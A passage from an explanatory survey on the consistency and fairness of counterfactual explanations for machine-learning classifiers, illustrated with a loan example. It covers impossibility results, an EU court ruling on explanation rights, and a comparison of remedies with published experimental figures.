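|d(x, E(x)) − d(y, E(y))| ≤ d(x, y) + d(E(x), E(y))

If two similar people get similar counterfactuals, the amounts they have to change must also be similar. Input consistency would therefore prevent what happened to Carl, but it would also forbid the harmless difference between Ana and Ben. Exact search would protect Carl and still allow that difference, because it keeps the amount of change similar for similar people.

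This protection depends on using the same distance to measure how similar two inputs are and how hard a change is to make. Jiang and colleagues distinguish fairness, which requires recourse to be similarly hard, from input consistency, which doesn't restrict how hard it is to change particular features. Suppose another applicant has the same income and savings as Ana, and both get the advice to earn 0.49 more. Ana can take extra shifts, but the other applicant cares for a parent and can't. Every measure in the table would be zero for this pair, because the classifier's features don't include how hard each person would find the change.

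Comparing groups can reveal some of these burdens. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on credit and recidivism prediction in which some demographic groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, than more privileged groups to get the same improvement. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) sets separate requirements for groups and for individuals, defining individual fairness as similar people receiving similar counterfactuals. Ana and Ben's advice would therefore count against an explainer. The paper also measures whether recourse is equally effective and offers equal choice.

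Different advice for similar people can be useful evidence about a model when the differences follow a pattern. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants from different demographic groups by merit and checks whether their explanations are consistent. If a woman is advised to save more and a similar man to earn more, the two options may be nearly tied for both applicants, with a small difference between them deciding which advice each receives. If the same difference in advice appears in most matched pairs, chance ties are an unlikely explanation, and an auditor has reason to check whether the model depends on sex.

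### When the difference is real

The main argument against input consistency is that two people's nearest routes to a different decision may really differ. Under Ana's lender, an applicant with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.8 needs only 0.2 more in savings, while an applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.2 needs only 0.2 more in income. We can connect the two by a chain of applicants, each almost identical to the next, so the nearest counterfactual must switch from raising savings to raising income somewhere along the chain.

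An explainer can avoid the switch only by recommending larger changes to some people than the classifier requires. If it recommended a higher income to everyone, the applicant with savings of 0.8 would have to raise their income by 0.8. The counterfactuals would all be valid, but that applicant might wrongly conclude that income was the main obstacle, and an engineer wouldn't learn how close the applicant was to approval.

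In some uses, people want the explanation to respond to small differences. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, give the example of research on how climate change affects sea turtles, where counterfactuals should perhaps be sensitive to changes in temperature. Their method assumes that small changes are unimportant, such as random noise. Whether two inputs count as similar therefore depends on the purpose, which also complicates the fairness argument. Artelt and colleagues call choosing a similarity measure a major challenge for individual fairness.

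### When the difference is arbitrary

When two routes are nearly tied, however, the choice between them reveals little about the classifier. The distances for Ana's two routes are 0.49 and 0.50. If the distance measure gave savings 3 per cent less weight, both she and Ben would get the advice to save. Rounding their figures to one decimal place would make them identical. Hancox-Li raises a similar concern about explanations that depend on differences smaller than the precision of the data.

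An approximate search makes the choice of counterfactual even more arbitrary. Its starting point and settings aren't part of the lender's decision, so the applicant learns nothing about that decision from differences caused by the search.

The size of the gap between the routes helps separate the two cases. For the applicant with savings of 0.8, the saving route is a quarter as long as the earning route, and small changes to the data or the distance measure won't reverse that. For Ana, the accurate answer is that the two routes are almost equally short. Hancox-Li argues that someone who gets one explanation, without being told that a hundred others would have served as well, would feel that crucial information was missing. Hancox-Li is discussing explanations from rival models, but Ben could say the same about rival routes. His best complaint is that nobody told him about the other route,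 and that complaint would be just as strong if Ana had received the same advice.

Consistency matters more when the two similar inputs belong to one person at different times. Wang and colleagues describe people who start following a counterfactual, ask again, and get a very different one that makes their earlier effort useless. If the classifier stays the same and the search always finds the closest counterfactual, this can't happen to someone who moves straight towards theirs. Any other counterfactual that was closer to a point on the way would also have been closer to the starting point.

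But few people will follow a straight line exactly. Suppose Ben has raised his savings to 0.53 when his income unexpectedly rises to 0.55. His nearest counterfactual now requires him to earn 0.45 more. Reaching his original target, savings of 1, would still get him the loan, but the new explanation omits this option.

We don't know how much such differences bother people. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on the question in the studies they surveyed, and Artelt and colleagues left the question of whether their measure matches people's sense of fairness for future work.

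### Which properties can hold together

Amgoud and Cooper study a much stronger form of consistency. Their Equivalence axiom requires an explainer to give the same explanations to everyone who receives the same decision. It is one of nine axioms for classifiers whose features each have a finite number of values. Four of the others are relevant here:

- *Success*: the explainer always returns at least one explanation.
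- *Novelty*: the explanation contains no value that the person already has.
- *Weak Validity*: giving this person the stated values changes the decision.
- *Strong Validity*: nobody who has the stated values receives the original decision.

Suppose a lender approves only people with both high income and high savings. The table compares nearest counterfactuals with a rule the lender could give every refused applicant.

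| Refused applicant | Nearest counterfactual | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, low savings | High income and high savings | High income and high savings |
| Low income, high savings | High income | High income and high savings |
| High income, low savings | High savings | High income and high savings |

The nearest counterfactuals satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. They fail Equivalence because the applicants get different answers. They also fail Strong Validity, since "high savings" is enough for the applicant with a high income but not for one with a low income. The shared rule satisfies Success, Equivalence and both forms of validity, but it fails Novelty because it includes features that some applicants already have.

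Any explanation that all three of this lender's refused applicants receive must be empty or repeat a value that one of them already has. This is because each of the four possible values (high or low income, and high or low savings) belongs to at least one of them. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy Success, Novelty and Equivalence for every classifier unless it sometimes gives empty explanations. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are also incompatible. In total, they identify seven incompatible sets of axioms and prove that some explainer satisfies any combination not ruled out by these sets or by a few simple implications.

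Every distance-based explainer that Amgoud and Cooper review satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, so none of them can satisfy Equivalence for every classifier. But applicants can receive different advice based on the same rule. Removing what each applicant already has from the shared rule gives exactly the nearest counterfactuals in the table. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this kind of subtraction always leaves a valid counterfactual, though not necessarily the nearest one.

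Equivalence applies to everyone with the same decision, however different they are, while input consistency applies only to similar people. Amgoud and Cooper mention input consistency as a further property, called stability, but it isn't one of the nine axioms, and none of the axioms refers to distance or cost. Their results therefore don't rule out input consistency or show whether it would be fair. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem on continuity is more relevant to whether an explainer can achieve input consistency.

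### What EU law requires

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

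The judgment allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. A national court may decide that the company can meet its duty by telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't specify a distance measure or require the smallest change.

It also does not require similar people to receive similar explanations. The Austrian court that referred the case wanted to check the "consistency and accuracy" of the company's information, but this concerned whether the information matched the assessment of that customer. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, also wrote of an "objectively verifiable consistency" between the method and the result. The company had given the customer a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice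 held that the company had to explain this difference between two results for the same person.

Comparisons with other people came up only as a way to check or understand the decision. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's assessment, all calculated by the same rule. The Advocate General suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help the customer understand the decision. Under the judgment, if the information contains other people's protected data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

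## What makes counterfactuals more consistent, and at what price

Ben's strongest complaint was that nobody told him about the other way to get a loan. If an explainer returns several counterfactuals, both he and Ana can see that they could either earn more or save more. Returning several also avoids the conflict between continuity and useful advice, because the impossibility theorem applies only to explainers that return a single recommended change. Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of explanations for this reason. Other remedies restrict which counterfactual the explainer may return, or change the classifier.

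### Returning several counterfactuals

Leofante and Potyka define an exhaustive explainer, which returns every valid counterfactual within distance c(x) + ε of an input x, where c(x) is the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual and ε is a tolerance. If two inputs in the same class are less than ε/2 apart, the nearest counterfactual of each also appears in the set returned for the other.

1. By the triangle inequality, d(y, p) ≤ d(y, x) + c(x), which is less than ε/2 + c(x).
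2. The costs c(x) and c(y) differ by at most the distance between x and y, so c(x) is less than c(y) + ε/2.
3. Therefore d(y, p) is less than c(y) + ε, and p is in the set for y.

Ana and Ben are 0.014 apart, so a tolerance of 0.05 is enough. Ana's set includes Ben's nearest counterfactual, and Ben's includes hers.

The set as a whole can still change abruptly. Consider the classifier that accepts x when |x| is at least 1, with ε = 0.1. An input of 0.049 gets counterfactuals on both sides. For an input of 0.051, the point −1 is 1.051 away, just over the limit of 1.049, so only counterfactuals on the right remain. The two sets are about 1 apart by Leofante and Potyka's set distance. The jump now occurs at −0.05 and 0.05 instead of at 0, but the explainer drops the farther option there and keeps the nearest one.

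The exhaustive explainer is impractical, because the set is typically infinite when features vary continuously and can grow exponentially with the number of features when they don't. Leofante and Potyka therefore approximate it in four steps:

1. Take the training examples that the classifier puts in another class, and order them by their distance from x.
2. Keep the closest ones, for instance the nearest 50 or 1,000.
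3. Starting with the closest, select an example only if its direction from x differs enough from the directions of those already selected.
4. On the line from x to each selected example, use binary search to find a valid point close to the decision boundary.

This approximation loses the guarantee because the nearest counterfactual may not lie on any of these lines. Leofante and Potyka compared it with DiCE on networks with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, allowing each method at most five counterfactuals per input. They added Gaussian noise to each input and measured the average set distance, which uses the mean gap in each direction instead of the largest. The table gives results for three of the five datasets, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes.

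| Data | Set distance, four-step method | Set distance, DiCE | Cost, four-step method | Cost, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1.83 |
| Online news | 0.88 | 1.73 | 2.70 | 3.59 |
| Spam | 0.50 | 4.20 | 1.12 | 7.26 |

The four-step method was more consistent and produced counterfactuals closer to the input. It was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data compared with 73 seconds for DiCE. But the results varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 around the average of 0.21 on the diabetes data.

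Part of the improvement may come from the lower cost, because counterfactuals closer to the input have less room to change. On the diabetes data, the set distance is 19 per cent of the cost for the four-step method and 18 per cent for DiCE, so the four-step method is no more consistent relative to cost. On the news data, the figures are 33 and 48 per cent, which suggests a gain. DiCE also starts from random points, so some of its variation would probably appear even without noise in the input.

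### Fixed reference points

The four-step method may get some of its consistency from the training examples, which stay fixed when the input changes. Leofante and Potyka tested a version that skips the binary search and returns the selected examples directly. The average set distance hardly changed on the diabetes data (0.22) and fell to 0.79 on the news data, but the distance from the input to the counterfactuals rose to 1.38 and 3.53.

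The effect was clearer in a variant that selects examples by the distance between them instead of by direction. On the news inputs used for tuning, skipping the binary search cut the set distance from 0.42 to 0.17 and raised the cost from 2.32 to 3.05. An explainer that returns training examples may also reveal real people's records.

Wang and colleagues' method, CEMSP, takes its reference points from normal ranges instead of individual records. It assumes that experts know this range for each feature, for example 18.5 to 24.9 for body mass index. It can move an abnormal feature only to the nearest end of its range, so two patients with indexes of 40 and 40.1 would both get the target 24.9. The method then finds every minimal set of such changes that alters the classifier's decision. For one patient in a hepatitis C dataset, it found four such sets, each of which lowered the liver enzyme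 AST from 75 to 35 and made one or two other changes.

When Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 0.1 to the inputs of three-layer networks, CEMSP's sets of counterfactuals changed less than those of five other explainers. One of the five was Stable Neighbor Search, which is designed to keep a counterfactual valid after retraining but not to keep its feature values the same.

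CEMSP can recommend a larger change than the classifier requires. For example, it recommends a body mass index of 24.9 even if 28 would be enough. To speed up the search, it also assumes that bringing another feature into its normal range never makes the desired class less likely. This assumption may not hold for a neural network, and where it fails, the method can miss valid counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues add that the search can take exponential time in the worst case, and that the method doesn't extend easily to more than two classes.

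### Requiring plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues propose returning the nearest *plausible* counterfactual. Their method estimates how common each point is among real data of the desired class and excludes points below a threshold. They tested it on three simple types of classifier, none of them a conventional neural network, with the same unit-variance noise as before. The table shows how switching from the nearest counterfactual to the nearest plausible one changed the median distance between the original input's counterfactual and the noisy input's, measured as the sum of absolute changes.

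| Data | Softmax regression | Decision tree | Learning vector quantization (compares inputs with class prototypes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.16 → 1.87 | 9.25 → 2.42 | 9.95 → 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | 24.04 → 22.48 | 24.05 → 23.11 | 23.34 → 21.42 |
| Digits | 53.71 → 48.78 | 56.56 → 49.40 | 57.66 → 49.46 |

Plausible counterfactuals moved 74 to 83 per cent less on the wine data, but only 4 to 14 per cent less on the other two datasets.

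Clustering probably explains much of the gain on the wine data. If plausible points all lie in a small region around the class average, counterfactuals chosen from them must be close together even for very different inputs, as when every applicant gets (2, 2). Artelt and colleagues measured only the shift caused by noise, but we could test this explanation by comparing counterfactuals for unrelated wines. If those were also close together, the explainer would be consistent mainly because it responds little to the input.

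The gain for breast cancer may have been so small because of how the data was prepared. The classifier used only 5 combinations of the 30 features. If the plausibility requirement applies only to those 5 combinations, noise in the other 25 directions carries over unchanged to the counterfactual. That noise alone would shift the counterfactual by about 22, close to the reported 21 to 23. For the digits, where the classifier used 40 combinations of 64 features, the same calculation gives about 31, so the plausible counterfactuals there still varied a good deal with the input.

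The gain on the wine data also depends on comparing counterfactuals instead of recommended changes. The noise moved the input by about 10, while the plausible counterfactual moved by about 2. The recommended change is the difference between the counterfactual and the input, so it must have shifted by roughly 8 or more. A person who follows the advice would therefore see less consistency than the table suggests.

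Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible guarantees consistency if the plausible points in the target region form a single closed convex region. Choosing the nearest point in that region by Euclidean distance then gives counterfactuals that are no farther apart than the inputs. If the plausible points form several clusters, similar inputs can get very different counterfactuals. For example, if the only plausible successful applicants under the loan rule, 2a + b ≥ 4, are close to (3, 1) or (1, 3), applicants at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) would be sent to different clusters, 2.8 apart. Their ordinary nearest counterfactuals are only 0.013 apart. The distance from each applicant to their counterfactual would also rise from about 0.45 to 2.

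### Plausibility and consistency in a 2025 comparison

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) combines plausibility with exact search. Like ECCCo, it uses conformal prediction, but it sets a separate threshold for each small neighbourhood of the data. It accepts a point only if there are labelled examples nearby and the desired class is the sole reasonable label there. A mixed-integer solver then finds the accepted point nearest to the original input. The method guarantees how often, on average within each neighbourhood, the set of reasonable labels contains the true one, but it doesn't guarantee input consistency.

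Bilkhoo and colleagues measured input consistency separately. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the counterfactuals of two similar inputs, divided by the distance from the first input to its counterfactual. The division penalises explainers whose counterfactuals are close to the input. For neural networks on California housing data, the last column roughly estimates the actual shift between counterfactuals by multiplying each average score by the average distance from input to counterfactual.

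| Explainer | Cost | Plausibility (higher is better) | Sensitivity | Rough shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.38 | 4.18 | 0.08 |
| Wachter and colleagues' gradient search | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Greedy search for confident predictions | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CONFEX with one threshold for all data | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
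| CONFEX with local thresholds | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

CONFEX with local thresholds was about 160 times as consistent as exact search by the sensitivity score, and about 15 times as consistent (before rounding) by the rough shift. Its cost was ten times as high. The greedy search had the best sensitivity score but the worst plausibility, so a good score doesn't require plausible counterfactuals.

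Plausibility does not always improve the score either. On German credit data with a random forest, CONFEX with local thresholds scored 0.028, worse than the 0.009 for the exact nearest counterfactual, but the CONFEX result varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference. CONFEX also had a higher cost, 2.58 compared with 1.69.

Keeping counterfactuals close to the input can also help. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested an explainer that searched only for points where the classifier was certain, and the explainer's performance varied considerably. Adding a distance penalty improved its plausibility and made it the most stable method in the comparison.

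### Returning a region

An explainer can also return a range of values. Maragno and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who would succeed with any salary from $50,000 to $54,200. With several features, the region is a box, and every point inside it is valid. Their algorithm alternates between two exact searches:

1. Find the nearest point that stays valid under every error on a list, which at first contains only "no error".
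2. Look for an error within the box that would make this point invalid.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to the first step. Otherwise, return the box.

For ReLU networks, the algorithm always finishes in a finite number of rounds, up to a small numerical tolerance. In tests with ten inputs per network, it reached the required distance from the decision boundary in every test but one, where it ran out of time for a fifth of the inputs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' nested search reached that distance for 0 to 80 per cent of inputs.

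The guarantee covers small deviations in carrying out a recommendation, but regions can also hide small differences between neighbours' counterfactuals. Suppose the loan explainer returns boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction. The applicant at (1, 1) gets a box centred on (1.52, 1.26), and the applicant at (1.1, 1) gets one centred on (1.54, 1.22). The boxes share 72 per cent of their area, so both applicants could aim for the same point. The centre of the first applicant's box is 0.58 away from them, farther than their nearest counterfactual, which is 0.45 away.

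Regions can also prevent jumps caused by small pockets of approval. The lender that approved incomes of 1 or more, and accidentally those from 0.2 to 0.25, gave applicants at 0.62 and 0.63 very different counterfactuals. If the region must be 0.1 wide, the pocket is too narrow to qualify, and both applicants are told to aim for an income between 1 and 1.1. The counterfactuals then no longer reveal the pocket, so an auditor would have to find it another way.

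Regions do not help when both target areas are wide. For the classifier that accepts x when |x| is at least 1, inputs of −0.01 and 0.01 get the regions from −1.2 to −1 and from 1 to 1.2. The centres of these regions are 2.2 apart, slightly farther apart than the original counterfactuals were.

Computing time is another limitation. For networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, finding a box that extended 0.05 in each direction took an average of 1.8 seconds on banknote data with 4 features and 5.9 seconds on diabetes data with 8 features. On radar data with 34 features, half of the 20 searches reached the 1,000-second limit.

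### Training a network to produce counterfactuals

A small change in the input can abruptly change the result of a search, whereas a trained generator applies the same function to every input. If the generator is an ordinary neural network, this function is continuous, and the counterfactuals of two inputs are at most k times as far apart as the inputs, where k is the function's Lipschitz constant.

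For classifiers covered by the impossibility theorem, that continuity guarantees that some inputs get an invalid counterfactual. Suppose a classifier accepts x only when |x| is at least 1, and people can change x by at most 1.2. A generator g must produce a counterfactual for every refused input, that is, every x between −1 and 1. An input of −0.9 can reach only the accepted region on the left, and an input of 0.9 only the one on the right, so g(−0.9) must be at most −1 and g(0.9) at least 1. If g is continuous, it also takes every value between −1 and 1, all of which the classifier refuses, so some inputs get an invalid counterfactual.

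The generator's Lipschitz constant, k, sets a minimum on the share of refused inputs that get an invalid counterfactual. The output has to rise by 2 to get from −1 to 1, which takes a stretch of inputs at least 2/k long. If refused inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 2, at least 1/k of them get an invalid counterfactual. This minimum is 10 per cent with k = 10 and 0.1 per cent with k = 1,000, but with the larger k the generator may magnify small differences between inputs a thousandfold.

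An explainer that always returned 1 would be valid, but the person at −0.9 could not get to 1. The lender could check each output and run an ordinary search whenever the output is invalid. This would help anyone given an invalid output, but the combined explainer would no longer be continuous.

Training can produce this failure. If a network learns to copy nearest counterfactuals by minimising squared error, examples near 0 pull its output towards both −1 and 1, so it may output their average, about 0, which is invalid. In Sahatova and colleagues' digit experiment, the trained generators were more consistent than REVISE but less often valid. Poor training could also explain the invalid counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show that continuity caused them.

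### Changing the classifier or the features

If a classifier's target region is closed and convex, and distance is Euclidean, then changing the input never moves the nearest counterfactual further than the input itself moved. Fokkema and colleagues note that any continuous, concave score (one whose graph never curves upwards) gives such a region. A lender's checklist also gives one if applicants have to pass every test and each test sets a limit on a weighted sum of features.

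Ana and Ben's lender, which accepts applicants with either enough income or enough savings, could make its explanations consistent by requiring both. Every refused applicant would then get a stable nearest counterfactual, but the lender would refuse many people who now qualify. Changing a decision rule to improve its explanations is hard to justify if the old rule made better decisions. Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable in general to use only very simple models.

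Choosing a different kind of classifier isn't enough by itself to make counterfactuals more consistent. In Bilkhoo and colleagues' tests on the housing data, the sensitivity of exact nearest counterfactuals was 4.2 for neural networks and 3.5 for random forests, a difference well within the variation between runs.

A lender might still find a better classifier without giving up accuracy. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) compares models that perform about equally well and finds large differences in how far an input's internal representation must move to change the prediction. These differences depend on how close the decision boundary is and whether real data lie nearby. The paper doesn't measure input consistency, but if the same distance measure applies, a closer boundary would limit how far a counterfactual can jump when the input changes slightly.

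Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining the decision through more abstract features in which the classifier is linear. The photo classifier, for example, requires a contrast of about 77 grey levels between the person and the background. If the explanation uses contrast, two nearly identical photos with a contrast of 1 get the same advice, to increase it by 76, even though the person is slightly lighter in one of them.

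The user then has to work out how to increase the contrast and may choose either direction. That is reasonable for a photograph, but a loan applicant told to improve their "financial strength" would still need to know whether to earn more or save more. Generating that more specific explanation would bring back the original problem.

### Comparing the remedies

These remedies can't be ranked using the studies' figures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, finds that measures of continuity define similar inputs differently. Some count inputs within a fixed distance, while others count the nearest neighbours or only inputs with the same predicted class. Some also divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The table therefore compares the remedies' guarantees and drawbacks.

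| Remedy | Guarantee for similar inputs | Evidence on input consistency | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every counterfactual within ε of the lowest cost | Each nearest counterfactual stays in the set if the input moves by less than ε/2 | Proof | Often infinitely many counterfactuals |
| A few diverse counterfactuals | None | Smaller set distances than DiCE on small networks | Several options to read, and the nearest may be missing |
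| Fixed normal ranges | None | Less change under noise than five other explainers | Needs expert knowledge and may ask for more than necessary |
| Plausible counterfactuals | No magnification if the permitted region is closed and convex | Large gains on wine data, small ones on breast cancer and digits | Usually larger changes, and several clusters can create new jumps |
| A region of valid points | None, though it rules out pockets narrower than the region | No direct measurements | Larger changes and long searches |
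| A trained generator | Continuous, with differences limited by its Lipschitz constant | More similar digit images than REVISE | Invalid or unreachable advice for some inputs when the theorem applies |
| A classifier with a closed convex target region | No magnification by Euclidean distance | Proof | May make worse decisions |
| More abstract features | No magnification in those features if the classifier is linear in them | Proof for linear classifiers | People must work out how to make the change |
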